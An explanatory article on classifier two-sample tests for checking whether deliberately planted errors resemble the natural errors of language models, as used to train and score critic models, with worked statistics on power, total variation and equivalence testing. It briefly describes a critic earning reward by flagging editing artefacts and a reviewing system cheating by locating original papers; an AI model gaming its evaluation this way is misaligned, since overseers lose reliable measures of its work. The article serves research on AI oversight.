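# Classifier two-sample tests for telling planted flaws from natural model errors

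## Planted errors, natural errors and why they are compared

A classifier two-sample test checks whether two collections of items come from the same source. The tester trains a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories, to tell the two collections apart. The tester then counts how often the classifier sorts new items correctly. If it does no better than guessing, the tester has found no difference between the collections.

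Researchers can apply this test to errors in AI output by comparing a collection of planted errors, which someone inserted on purpose, with a collection of natural errors, which models made on their own. The comparison matters because much of the work on checking AI output relies on planted errors to draw conclusions about natural ones.

People inserted errors on purpose long before language models existed. In 1971 the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg proposed hiding known bugs in a program to train and evaluate the programmers who had to find them. He took the idea from radar systems, which occasionally showed operators an artificial aircraft to keep them alert. Harlan Mills of IBM soon used seeded bugs to estimate what share of a program's other bugs testers had found. If testers find eight of ten seeded bugs, they have probably found about four-fifths of the others. That inference holds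 only if the seeded bugs are about as hard to find as the rest. Weinberg had already conceded that nobody could imitate a real bug as well as a radar system imitates an aircraft.

### One bug, two origins

Suppose that a user asks a language model for a function, in the programming language Python, that makes a list of n lists. A correct answer is:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [ [] for _ in range(n) ]
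```

Somebody now edits the last line:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced OpenAI's bug-finding model CriticGPT, includes an example of a bug made by editing correct Python code. The correct version builds a new empty list on each of n passes, while the edited version builds one list and repeats the reference to it n times. *Names and values*, a Python tutorial, explains this difference using the rows of a game board. Both versions print as n empty lists, so the fault shows only when the caller adds an item to one list and it appears in all of them.

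The edited line is a planted error, an error that a person, rule or model deliberately inserts into an output. The function around it is the host text, the term for any answer, program or proof that contains an error. A natural error is one that a model makes while trying to do the task correctly.

The code `[[]] * n` could be a planted error or a natural one, and the characters alone don't show which. People often write this line by mistake. Wehren (2005), in *trouble with lists*, answered a puzzled beginner by quoting the warning in the Python library reference that the behaviour "often haunts new Python programmers". If a language model writes the line unprompted, it has made a natural error identical to the planted one.

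Comparing one planted error with one natural error is therefore of little use. The comparison has to be between the distributions of whole collections, where a distribution describes which items can occur and how often each does. If editors plant the list bug in one answer out of twenty, but it occurs in only one in ten thousand of a model's own failures, the two distributions differ, even though each planted bug could pass for a natural one.

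The definition of a natural error excludes human mistakes, such as the bugs in a project's history or the flaws in published papers. Much of the available research uses these mistakes as its standard of realism for lack of a better one, but they may well differ from the model errors they stand in for.

### Why researchers plant errors

A critic is a model trained to point out errors in another model's output. To train or score one, developers need texts for which they already know what it should report. Natural errors take a lot of work to collect. Many answers contain no serious mistake, so someone must read a great number of them to find a few failures, and a competent reader must confirm each suspected failure.

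Scientific papers are harder still. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to compare automatic reviewers. He rejected human peer review as the yardstick because its quality varies so widely. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) also planted errors, in papers from eight subject areas ranging from econometrics to genomics, to test reviewing systems against errors whose location they knew.

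Whoever plants an error knows the answer before the critic sees the text. For each planted error, the records behind *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) give the location, the original and injected text, the type of error, its severity, a description and the correct answer. For the list function, such a record would contain both versions of the return line and a note that all n entries refer to one list. A grader then only has to decide whether the critic's comment describes this fault. McAleese and colleagues give a related reason for planting errors, which concerns training. People who rank several critiques of the same code struggle to judge obscure complaints and may not notice what every critique has missed, so a known bug gives them something specific to look for.

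Planting errors also lets researchers control what the test contains. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) vary how close each inserted contradiction is to a paper's main claims, so they can grade errors by severity. Because the contradictions are new, a reviewing system cannot look them up online, although it could cheat by finding the original paper and comparing the two versions.

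However, the record covers only the planted flaws. Suppose that the answer with the list function also contains a second function, with a bug that nobody has noticed. A critic that reports this bug is right, but a scorer who checks its comments against the record will count the report as a false alarm. *When Does a Second Model Help?* acknowledges that its own scoring can miscount correct reports in this way. Litvak did not measure false alarms, because the papers he started from had flaws of their own that he had not assessed.

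### Ways of planting

The easiest method is mutation by rule, in which a program searches for a pattern and replaces it, for instance by turning every list comprehension that builds empty lists into a multiplication. Rules can also plant errors in written reasoning. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes training data in which four-fifths of the worked solutions stay intact and the others receive one to four errors at randomly chosen steps. A rule produces only the errors that its author thought of, and the choice of rules also determines which errors are common. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), which corrupts reasoning steps to train a step-by-step checker, logical templates readily produce confusions of AND with OR. The researchers adjusted the mix to keep such frequent errors from dominating,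 but left it uneven.

People can also plant errors by hand. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to explain each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors were also asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This check favours bugs that are hard for one particular critic to catch, which is useful for training but doesn't ensure that models make such errors themselves.

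More recent work often uses a model to plant the errors. Teo and colleagues have one map a paper's claims and evidence as a network, pick points in it and contradict the passages found there. The instructions can include an explicit request for realism, as in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), where one prompt has a model add a spurious detail to a piece of feedback and make the addition "feel natural". In *BugPilot* (2025), Sonwane, White and colleagues tell a coding agent, a model that can open files and run commands, to break an existing software project. They keep the result only if at least one of the project's tests then fails.

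Whoever plants the errors must also choose what kind of change to make. Examples in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) include a speed-up of 2.25 times that is changed to 2.5 times in the introduction but not in the results, and a method that "performs comparably" to earlier ones but is changed to surpass them all. Litvak found his first batch of errors too easy and turned to deletion, for example removing the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its key measure. A deletion leaves no faulty passage to inspect, so judging whether such an error looks natural requires examining the host text as a whole.

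### Where natural errors come from

The direct way to collect natural errors is to give a model ordinary tasks and keep the outputs that fail. This is easy for the list function. A researcher can request the function many times, run a test that adds an item to one list, and save every answer in which the other lists change too. Most tasks have no such test, so a person or another model has to label the outputs. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) uses a stronger model to mark the segments of real responses that misreport the data in a table. The errors are natural, but the collection also includes correct segments that the stronger model flagged by mistake, and it leaves out any errors that model missed.

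Another source of natural errors is those that reviewers have already reported. McAleese and colleagues drew on answers that a rater had scored low while describing a clear problem. Such a collection contains only errors that somebody noticed. A hurried rater would often miss the list bug, which is invisible until the caller changes something, so it would be rarer in this collection than in the model's actual output. A comparison between planted errors and these natural ones therefore also reflects which errors raters notice.

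Semi-natural errors fall between planted and natural ones. They are genuine model errors that researchers obtain by arranging conditions in which errors are likely. The term comes from *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of benchmarks for detecting false or unsupported statements in model output. One of its examples is a dataset whose makers ask a model questions but withhold the context needed to answer them. In another, the makers select real user queries that models tend to get wrong.

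Sonwane and colleagues collect software bugs that the model was not asked to write. They ask a coding agent to add a feature to a project without breaking anything that already works, and they save the cases in which an existing test fails. For the list function, one might ask for the shortest possible code and save the answers that contain `[[]] * n`. The mistakes are the model's own, but the task affects how common each kind is. A request for short code will produce more mistakes caused by shortening than ordinary use does.

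### What goes wrong if the two kinds differ

A critic trained on planted errors can learn to recognise signs of editing instead of the errors themselves. Suppose the host text has a comment above the return line promising a fresh list for every entry, and an editor plants `[[]] * n` without changing the comment. A critic that sees many such examples can earn its reward by flagging any line that disagrees with its comment, without learning anything about references. That strategy fails when a model makes the mistake naturally and writes a comment that fits its mistaken code, as it may well do.

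Planted errors can also bias tests, in either direction. Teo and colleagues warn that contradictions written by a model may be easier to recognise than genuine errors because of their unnatural wording. A reviewer's score would then be too high. If the people planting errors discard every one that an existing critic catches, the score may be too low. Without knowing something about how the planted errors differ from natural ones, a tester cannot tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

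The mix of planted errors matters as well as how realistic each one is. Litvak, who spread his errors evenly over categories, points out that nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. A reviewer that catches every arithmetic error but no missing disclosures would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of both. If real papers contain nine missing disclosures for every arithmetic error, it would find only one in ten of their errors, even if every planted error in the test was perfectly lifelike.

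### Validity, resemblance and transfer

Discussions of whether planted errors are "realistic" tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

A planted item is valid if it is really wrong, and some may not be. For example, `[[]] * n` does no harm if the calling program only replaces whole entries and never changes a list in place, so a critic that passes over it may be making a sensible judgement. The video-feedback prompt asks for a detail that is "either irrelevant" or factually incorrect, and an irrelevant detail can be true. Litvak spot-checked his 100 errors but did not verify each one by hand. Somebody has to run the code or read the text carefully to settle whether an item is valid.

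Researchers test resemblance, or whether planted errors look like natural ones, with a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell the two apart. (McAleese and colleagues use the same word for a classifier that predicts whether anyone has tampered with a piece of code. That task is different because untampered code may contain no error.) The researcher labels each example as planted or natural, sets some examples aside before training, and scores the discriminator only on those held-out examples. This is necessary because a classifier can memorise its training examples and score perfectly on them without having found any general difference.

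A discriminator may read the text directly or work from an embedding, a vector of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a text. Texts with similar content usually have similar embeddings, so one can also compare two collections by checking whether their embeddings occupy the same region. Both methods test only whether the collections resemble each other. A discriminator can therefore fail to separate planted from natural items even if half of the planted ones are harmless, as long as a similar share of the natural ones are false positives.

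Whether training or testing on planted errors transfers to natural ones needs a separate experiment. The experiment could train a critic on planted errors and test it on natural ones, or score several reviewers on both and check whether their ranking holds. Transfer is more plausible when the two kinds of error resemble each other, but resemblance is neither sufficient nor necessary. For example, if contractors always put spaces around the multiplication sign and the model never does, a discriminator could identify every planted `[[]] * n` by its spacing. A critic trained on the same examples might still ignore the spaces, learn what a shared reference does, and find the bug wherever a model makes it.

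## How a classifier two-sample test works

Most classical tests for whether two samples come from the same distribution compare one number per item, such as its length, but no single number captures a faulty program or proof. In *On Multivariate Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Testing* (2003), Friedman addressed this by training a classifier on both samples together. The classifier scores how likely each item is to belong to the first sample, and an ordinary one-number test then compares the two samples' scores. Physicists used a related method to discover the Higgs boson, announced in 2012. They trained a classifier on simulated data and counted how many real observations fell in the region the classifier had selected (Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy, *Minimax optimal testing by classification*, 2023).

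*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) compared the classifier's accuracy with chance instead of comparing scores. Several later papers compare their own tests with this version, usually abbreviated C2ST. None of these statistical papers deals with planted errors. Their evidence comes from data such as simulated numbers, images and conference papers, so the mathematics applies to error data but the success rates may not.

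### The five steps

Suppose that a researcher has 400 answers with planted errors and 400 with natural ones.

1. The researcher labels every planted item 1 and every natural item 0.
2. They shuffle the 800 items and split them, for instance into 600 for training and 200 for testing.
3. They train a discriminator on the training part. For any text, it outputs an estimated probability that the error is planted.
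4. They run it on the test part, treat a probability above one half as a verdict of "planted", and work out the share of correct verdicts.
5. They compute a p-value, the probability of an accuracy at least this high if planted and natural errors came from the same distribution. If it falls below a significance level chosen beforehand, usually 5%, they reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same.

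The last step depends on how accuracy varies when the text carries no information about the label. Each verdict is then equivalent to a fair coin toss, so the number of correct verdicts out of n follows a binomial distribution with p = 1/2. For large n, the accuracy is roughly normally distributed around 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). With 200 test items, the standard deviation is about 3.5 percentage points, which puts the cut-off for rejection at about 55.8%.

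The exact cut-off is slightly stricter because the number of correct verdicts must be whole. The chance of getting 112 or more of the 200 right by guessing is just above 5%, so an exact test requires at least 113.

### How many items it takes

Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Let the trained discriminator have a true accuracy of 1/2 + ε, meaning its accuracy over an unlimited supply of new items. According to Lopez-Paz and Oquab, the power is approximately

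Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1−α)/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

Here n is the number of test items and α is the significance level. Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The numerator compares the expected excess over 50% with the excess needed for rejection, both multiplied by √n. The denominator is the standard deviation of a single verdict.

At α = 0.05, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645. With 200 test items and a true accuracy of 55%, ε√n is 0.05 × 14.14 = 0.707, so the top line is 0.707 − 0.822 = −0.115. Dividing by 0.497 gives −0.23, and Φ(−0.23) is about 0.41. The researcher would miss this difference nearly six times out of ten. The same formula gives the other entries here:

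| True accuracy | Power with 200 test items | Test items needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14% | about 3,860 |
| 55% | 41% | about 620 |
| 60% | 89% | about 150 |
| 70% | over 99% | about 40 |

If a classifier's accuracy is half as far above chance, detecting the difference takes roughly four times as many test items. When a test with 200 items fails to reject, it is therefore still quite possible that the true accuracy is several points above chance. Showing that the difference is small requires an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance.

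The true accuracy in the table is the accuracy of the discriminator that the researcher trained. More training data would usually raise it, but each item used for training leaves one fewer for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe this as a trade-off, because a flexible classifier finds complicated patterns that a simple one misses but needs more training data, which leaves a smaller test set.

### From accuracy to total variation

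A p-value depends on both the number of items and how different the two collections are. Total variation distance (TV) measures only the difference. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

Its link to accuracy takes only a few lines to derive. A discriminator divides all possible texts into a region A, where its verdict is "planted", and the rest. Write P(A) for the share of planted errors that fall in A, and Q(A) for the share of natural errors that do. The discriminator is right about P(A) of the planted errors and 1 − Q(A) of the natural ones. Its balanced accuracy is the average of these:

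[P(A) + 1 − Q(A)] / 2 = 1/2 + [P(A) − Q(A)] / 2

The best discriminator uses the region A where P(A) − Q(A) is largest. That largest gap is TV by definition, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 1/2 + TV/2. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated content, cites Le Cam's lemma, an equivalent result that the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is 1 − TV.

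For example, suppose that half of the planted bugs in a collection are shared references like `[[]] * n`, 30% are loops that stop one step early and 20% use the wrong variable. Among the natural bugs, the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. Suppose also that bugs of the same kind look alike whatever their origin. The best rule labels shared references as planted and wrong variables as natural, and it can label the loops either way. The largest gap is 50% − 20%, so TV is 0.3 and no discriminator can have a balanced accuracy above 65%.

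Researchers usually have to reason in the other direction, from accuracy to TV. A true balanced accuracy of 55% means that TV is at least 0.1. TV could be higher, because a better discriminator might have been more accurate.

A similar limit applies to AUC. As the threshold for a verdict of "planted" moves, the share of planted errors above it can exceed the share of natural errors above it by at most TV, and it cannot exceed 1. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) works out the largest area that this constraint allows:

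AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.3, the upper bound on the AUC is 0.755. The best discriminator for the three kinds of bug has an AUC of 0.695, so the bound is not always attainable. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) concludes from a plot of the same bound that an AUC above 0.9 requires a TV above 0.5. Solving the formula gives a threshold of about 0.55.

These limits concern single items, and collections are easier to tell apart. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) applies the AUC formula to batches of texts from one source, and the TV between batches grows with batch size. With enough test items, a C2ST can therefore be almost certain to reject the null hypothesis even if its discriminator classifies only 55% of them correctly.

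### Using scores instead of verdicts

Accuracy treats predicted probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 the same, so it discards information about how strongly each item points to one sample or the other. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, analyzed this loss in a case simple enough to work out exactly, where the two samples are bell-shaped clouds of points that differ only in their averages. They found that a test based on a linear classifier's accuracy needs a sample larger than the best possible test does, by a constant factor. The later journal version, by Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), also identifies conditions under which Hotelling's test, a direct comparison of averages, is optimal.

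Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, put that factor at 6.3 or more for a classifier that trains on half the data and tests on the other half. Under a different assumption, that the number of measurements per item stays fixed, Ramdas and colleagues' formulas for weak differences imply a factor nearer 2.5. In Rosenblatt and colleagues' simulations of samples of 40 items with 23 measurements each, direct comparisons of averages detected differences of intermediate strength more often than accuracy did. One reason is that accuracy over 40 items can take only about 40 values, so the test's actual false-alarm rate is often below the 5% allowed.

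In both studies, the competing tests suited the difference built into the experiments. Nobody knows beforehand how planted and natural errors will differ, so a test for shifted averages is a poor replacement for a flexible classifier. It makes more sense to keep the classifier and use its scores.

AUC measures how well the classifier's scores rank planted errors above natural ones. Testing whether it exceeds 0.5 is equivalent to a Mann–Whitney test, which Friedman suggested as one way to compare scores. Suppose the scores of planted and natural errors follow bell curves of equal width, and the best threshold gives 55% accuracy. The AUC is then about 0.57. With 100 test items of each kind, a test on AUC detects the difference about 53% of the time, compared with 41% for a test on accuracy. Reaching 80% power takes about 415 items in total with AUC and 620 with accuracy.

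The most powerful test of one known distribution against another uses the likelihood ratio, which is an item's probability under the first divided by its probability under the second. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) points out that a classifier's predicted probabilities supply this ratio. When the samples are the same size, the ratio is the odds of the predicted probability, so a text with a 0.8 probability of being planted is four times as probable among planted errors as among natural ones. The paper's first test averages the logarithm of these odds over one of the samples. Its second measures how much the predicted probabilities vary, since they should all be the same if the distributions are. In simulations with normally distributed samples and 100 measurements per item, the first test had more power than accuracy tests using the same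 kind of classifier.

This gain depends on accurate probabilities. The proof assumes that the classifier's estimates approach the true probabilities everywhere as the samples grow, a condition Cai and colleagues themselves call "somewhat strong and artificial". Large neural networks trained on few examples often give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and a few confident mistakes can then dominate an average of log odds. AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the classifier ranks the examples.

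Gerber and colleagues prove that, for several broad families of distributions, a test based on accuracy needs close to the smallest number of items that any test would need in the worst case. They too had suspected that yes-or-no verdicts lose too much information. The proof requires a carefully chosen classifier, which for some families must give one of its two verdicts only rarely. Because ordinary training aims at high accuracy, they recommend training for the power of the test instead.

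### Permutation tests

The list bug shows why a lopsided classifier can be useful and why the coin-toss calculation undervalues it. Suppose the bug occurs in one in twenty planted items and almost no natural ones, and the collections are otherwise the same. A discriminator that flags only this bug, tested on 100 planted and 100 natural items, would typically flag five planted items and no natural ones. It would classify 105 of the 200 items correctly, or 52.5%, which gives a binomial p-value of about 0.26. But if the labels were random, the chance that all five flagged items would be planted is only about 3%.

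The second calculation is a permutation test. It keeps the items and verdicts fixed, reassigns the labels at random many times, and counts how often the result is at least as strong as the real one. The binomial calculation is inaccurate here because the test set contains exactly 100 items of each kind. A discriminator that gives nearly all of them the same verdict will always get close to half right, so its accuracy varies much less than coin tosses would. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (Hediger, Michel and Näf, 2019) corrects for this differently, by estimating the variation from the separate error rates on the two kinds.

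A permutation test works with any statistic, including AUC and average log odds. The researcher computes the statistic on the real labels, then recomputes it on many random shuffles of those labels. If 19 of 999 shuffles give a value at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02. The 1s are added because the real labelling counts as one of the arrangements, so 100 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/101.

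If the classifier has never trained on the test items, shuffling their labels is enough, without retraining. If the same items are used for training and scoring, for example because the collection is too small to split, Friedman shuffles the labels of the whole collection and retrains the classifier after each shuffle. Every shuffled run then has the same opportunity to memorise as the real one, which keeps the false-alarm rate correct. The test may still have little power, because, as Rosenblatt and colleagues note, a sufficiently flexible classifier scores close to 100% on its own training items whatever their labels, so the real labelling no longer stands out. Retraining a large language model hundreds of times also takes a lot of compute, so a separate test set or a small classifier is more practical.

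### Small and unequal samples

Natural errors are harder to collect, so a researcher may well have ten times as many planted ones. With 1,000 planted and 100 natural errors, a discriminator that labels every error "planted" is right 91% of the time without having learned to tell the two apart, and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

Reporting balanced accuracy only partly solves the problem, because ordinary training with a threshold of one half still favours the larger class. Hediger and colleagues prove that the test can then miss a real difference even when the classifier is built from the two exact distributions. They move the threshold to the share of planted items in the training data, which would be 0.91 in this example. An item then counts as planted only if the classifier gives it a higher probability of being planted than the imbalance alone would suggest.

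Extra planted errors help train the discriminator but improve the test much less. If only 100 natural errors are available for testing, adding planted errors can never make the estimate of balanced accuracy more precise than it would be with 200 of each. At a true balanced accuracy of 55%, power rises from 41% with 100 of each to at most 64%.

Cross-validation makes fuller use of scarce natural errors. The researcher divides the data into several parts and tests on each in turn, training on the others. Each item is classified by a model that was not trained on it, but the models share training data, so their predictions are not independent and the researcher should compute the p-value by shuffling the labels and retraining. Hediger and colleagues use a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each train on a random resample of the data. About a third of the trees are trained without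 any given item, and testing the item on those trees removes the need for a separate test set. In their simulations, this increased power substantially.

Some methods compare two samples without classifying held-out items. In *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps*, Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero (2022) arrange all the items on a grid, with similar ones close together, and compare how many from each sample land in each cell. On one set of astronomical data, their test missed far fewer differences than two standard C2STs, even with small samples. They suggest this may be because it used every item.

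### Which discriminator to train

A C2ST can detect only the differences that its discriminator can pick up. Friedman warned that the test's power depends heavily on the choice of discriminator, and recommended decision trees when the samples differ on a few measurements and methods based on overall similarity when they differ on many.

For text, the classifier that needs the least computation is a bag-of-words classifier, which counts how often each word or symbol occurs and ignores the order. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used this approach to tell machine-learning papers on different subjects apart. With 138 to 394 test items and a significance level of 1%, a small neural network detected every difference in subject in all 500 trials, and two samples of papers on the same subject produced a false alarm in 0.2% of trials. It relied on word stems such as "markov" and "infer" for Bayesian statistics.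 Planted errors are harder to detect this way because editing one line of a long program barely changes its word counts. The classifier may instead pick up differences in the subject or length of the host text, which the researcher has to control for separately.

Word counts also miss a mismatch such as `[[]] * n` under a comment describing fresh lists, because each part is ordinary by itself. A simulated example from Hediger and colleagues has the same structure. They drew 300 items from each of two distributions, with five measurements per item. Each measurement has the same distribution in both samples, but two of them are correlated in only one sample. Their random forest detected the difference. In their other simulations, forests did best when individual measurements differed, but kernel tests, which compare overall similarity between items, did better when the measurements combined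 differently.

An embedding gives a simple classifier some access to meaning and context without much training data. The researcher computes a vector for each text once, then trains a classifier such as logistic regression on the vectors, which is quick enough to repeat for every shuffle. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, describes a similar test that finds a flat boundary between the samples, measures each item's position along a line perpendicular to it, and compares the positions by permutation. However, a vector for a whole program mostly reflects what the program does rather than the error in it. Embedding only the passage around the error would help, but the researcher would then have to locate the natural errors too and cut out passages by the same rule for both kinds.

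Fine-tuning a language model means continuing its training on the labelled items. The fine-tuned model can compare a comment with the code below it, or a conclusion with the steps before it. It is the most flexible of these options and the most likely to memorise a few hundred examples.

The choice of input also determines which differences the classifier can detect. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained classifiers to tell photographs from images produced by a neural network. Classifiers that worked on raw pixels were almost perfect however good the images looked, because the generating network left faint checkerboard patterns. When the researchers switched to features from a network trained on natural photographs, the scores separated good generators from bad ones. For planted errors, a classifier that reads raw characters can pick up an editor's spacing habits, which an embedding may lose. A researcher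 interested in the errors themselves may prefer the embedding, while one who worries that a critic will use any sign of editing should use the raw text.

Trying several discriminators is reasonable if the choice between them uses only the training part. When there is no real difference, someone who runs three independent tests at the 5% level and reports the best result will still find one about 14% of the time.

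### Keeping versions of a host text together

Datasets of planted errors often contain several versions of the same host text, and a random split can then invalidate the test. Suppose an editor plants ten different errors in each of 20 programs, while the 200 natural errors come from 200 other programs. After a random split, nearly every planted test item has other versions of its program in the training data. A discriminator can label the item "planted" from the program alone, and its accuracy may approach 100% even if the planted and natural errors are of exactly the same kind.

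A random split can also bias accuracy downward. Suppose each program appears twice, once with a planted error and once with a natural one. If the natural version lands in the training set and the planted version in the test set, a discriminator may recognise the program and wrongly label the planted version "natural". Accuracy can then fall below 50% and hide a real difference.

In both cases, the solution is to split by host text, so that all versions of a program go to either training or testing. Answers to the same request should also stay together, because a model that writes the list function a hundred times will produce many near copies.

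A grouped split stops the discriminator from recognising test programs, but the test items are still not independent. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's binomial calculation assumes independent verdicts, whereas versions of one program tend to receive the same verdict. Suppose a test set has 200 items from 20 programs, each with ten versions of the same kind, and the correctness of verdicts within a program has a correlation of 0.3. The 200 items then carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the 55.8% cut-off would produce a false alarm about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

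Shuffling individual labels has the same flaw, since the permutation test that Rosenblatt and colleagues describe also assumes independent sampling. The shuffling has to match how the labels arose. If a program's versions are all planted or all natural, the researcher should keep their labels together and shuffle across programs. If each program has one version of each kind, the researcher should swap labels within programs.

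The number of host texts therefore strictly limits what the test can show. With three planted and three natural programs in the test set, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05, however many versions each program has. With four of each, there are 70 ways. Planting one error in each of 200 programs makes a much stronger test than planting ten in each of 20, even though the total number of errors is the same.

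## What near-chance and high accuracy show

A discriminator may sort planted and natural errors with about 50% accuracy because the two distributions are close. But it may also be too weak to detect the difference. For example, a discriminator that only counts words can't detect that a comment contradicts the code below it. Or the test set may be too small. By the power formula, a test with 200 items misses a true accuracy of 55% more often than it detects it. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these three explanations, and only the first supports relying on planted errors.

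### Too few natural errors

Fabricated citations allow a fairly direct comparison of planted and natural errors. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries for testing software that checks references. Most of its false entries are planted, for instance by giving a paper another paper's authors or changing a word in its title. Another 108 are false citations that audits found in published papers.

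For nine types of error, the researchers compared the real and planted citations on title length, number of authors and year. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions (the share of entries at or below each value). Six of the nine types showed no significant difference. The other three differed mainly in the number of authors, which averaged two or three in the real citations and three or four in the planted ones.

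Kim and colleagues decline to call real and planted entries equivalent, because each type had only about 5 to 20 real entries. With 10 real and 30 planted entries, the test rejects at the 5% level only if the observed gap is roughly 0.5 or more. If the true gap were 0.5, a cut-off on that one feature could reach a balanced accuracy of 75%, and the test could easily miss a feature that separates the two kinds almost that well.

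The three features also left out a difference that the same researchers found elsewhere, in how many fields of each false entry, such as the title, authors or venue, failed a check. Only 13% of the entries made by altering a real citation had more than one faulty field, compared with 79% of the natural false citations. A rule that labels every entry with several faults "natural" would have a balanced accuracy of about 83%. Part of the gap between 13% and 79% probably arises because the benchmark has roughly equal numbers of each type of false citation, whereas 40 of the 72 natural cases that the researchers classified were entirely invented papers, which tend to be wrong in several fields.

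### A judge that almost always gave the same answer

Evidence about weak discriminators comes from the related problem of telling synthetic text from real text. Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, generated 10,000 course reviews to train models that detect what students praise or criticise. To check realism, they ran three rounds in which a language model judged 30 real and 30 synthetic reviews one at a time. After a round in which the model recognised synthetic reviews, they could rewrite the generating prompt to remove the cues it had named.

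In the last round the judge was right 43.3% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 31.6% to 55.9%. The researchers had set a margin of 10 points on either side of 50% and concluded that the interval was too wide to support equivalence to chance. With only 60 judgements, even a score of exactly 50% would have given an interval from about 38% to 62%, so no result could have met that margin.

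The judge also recognised none of the 30 synthetic reviews in that round. All 26 of its correct answers were about real reviews, so it called 56 of the 60 reviews real and would have scored close to 50% whatever the synthetic ones were like. In a separate test, the language model GPT-5.4 distinguished whole synthetic reviews from real ones with 93% accuracy and flagged 97.5% of the synthetic reviews. The reviews in the two tests may have differed, but it is hard to take the earlier score as evidence that the synthetic reviews were realistic.

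Accuracy also depends on how much text the discriminator sees. When GPT-5.4 judged single sentences, its accuracy fell to 60%. On 300 sentences, that is still well above chance, so Aperstein and Apartsin overstate the similarity when they describe single synthetic sentences as nearly indistinguishable from real ones. The judge flagged 37% of synthetic sentences and 16% of real ones, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.2, apart from sampling error. Aperstein and Apartsin attribute the higher accuracy on whole reviews to the weak signal in each sentence adding up. A discriminator that sees only the edited line of a program could likewise score near chance even when the whole program would reveal the edit.

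### Testing whether a difference is small

An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses of an ordinary C2ST. Its null hypothesis is that the discriminator's accuracy differs from 50% by at least some margin. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the researcher may conclude that the accuracy is within that margin of 50%.

With a margin of 5 points, the researcher runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to reject an accuracy of 55% or more and the other to reject an accuracy of 45% or less. Both must succeed, which is equivalent to a 90% confidence interval lying entirely between 45% and 55%. The lower limit matters because an accuracy consistently below 50% also reveals a difference, because reversing every verdict would raise it above 50%. Accuracy below 50% can also be a sign that versions of the same host text are in both the training and test sets.

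Suppose the true accuracy is exactly 50% and the researcher wants an 80% chance of passing. Each of the two tests may then fail at most 10% of the time. The standard normal values for 95% and 90% are 1.645 and 1.282, and the standard deviation of the accuracy is 1/(2√n), so the number of test items is

n = [(1.645 + 1.282) / (2 × 0.05)]² ≈ 857

With about 860 items, the interval extends 2.8 points in each direction, so the observed accuracy has to fall between 47.8% and 52.2%. If the true accuracy is 52%, which is still inside the margin, the chance of passing drops to about 54%. Other margins give these numbers:

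| Margin around 50% | Test items for 80% power |
|---|---|
| ±10 points | about 215 |
| ±5 points | about 860 |
| ±3 points | about 2,380 |
| ±2 points | about 5,350 |

The 860 items are independent test items, and training the discriminator requires additional ones. Half of the 860 would have to be natural errors, about four times the number of real false citations in Kim and colleagues' benchmark.

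The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the result. One way is to decide how large a difference in critics' detection rates between planted and natural errors is acceptable. If TV were at most 0.1, no critic's detection rate could differ by more than 10 percentage points, because TV limits the difference in probability for every event, including the event that a given critic finds the error.

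Passing an equivalence test with a 5-point margin only limits how much more often this particular discriminator answers "planted" for texts with planted flaws than for texts with natural errors, to 10 points. A different discriminator, or a critic, might divide the same texts differently and produce a much larger gap.

### Why a low score cannot certify closeness

Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *ICare-DT*, make this limit precise for a common kind of discriminator. They altered some values in real intensive-care records to simulate responses to drugs, then checked the realism of the results with a C2ST, which they call an audit. It reduces each patient's record to 644 numbers, such as the average heart rate, and trains a linear classifier, which scores each record by a weighted sum of those numbers. They decided beforehand that the simulated records would pass if the AUC was 0.75 or less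 and some simpler checks succeeded. The records passed with an AUC of 0.572.

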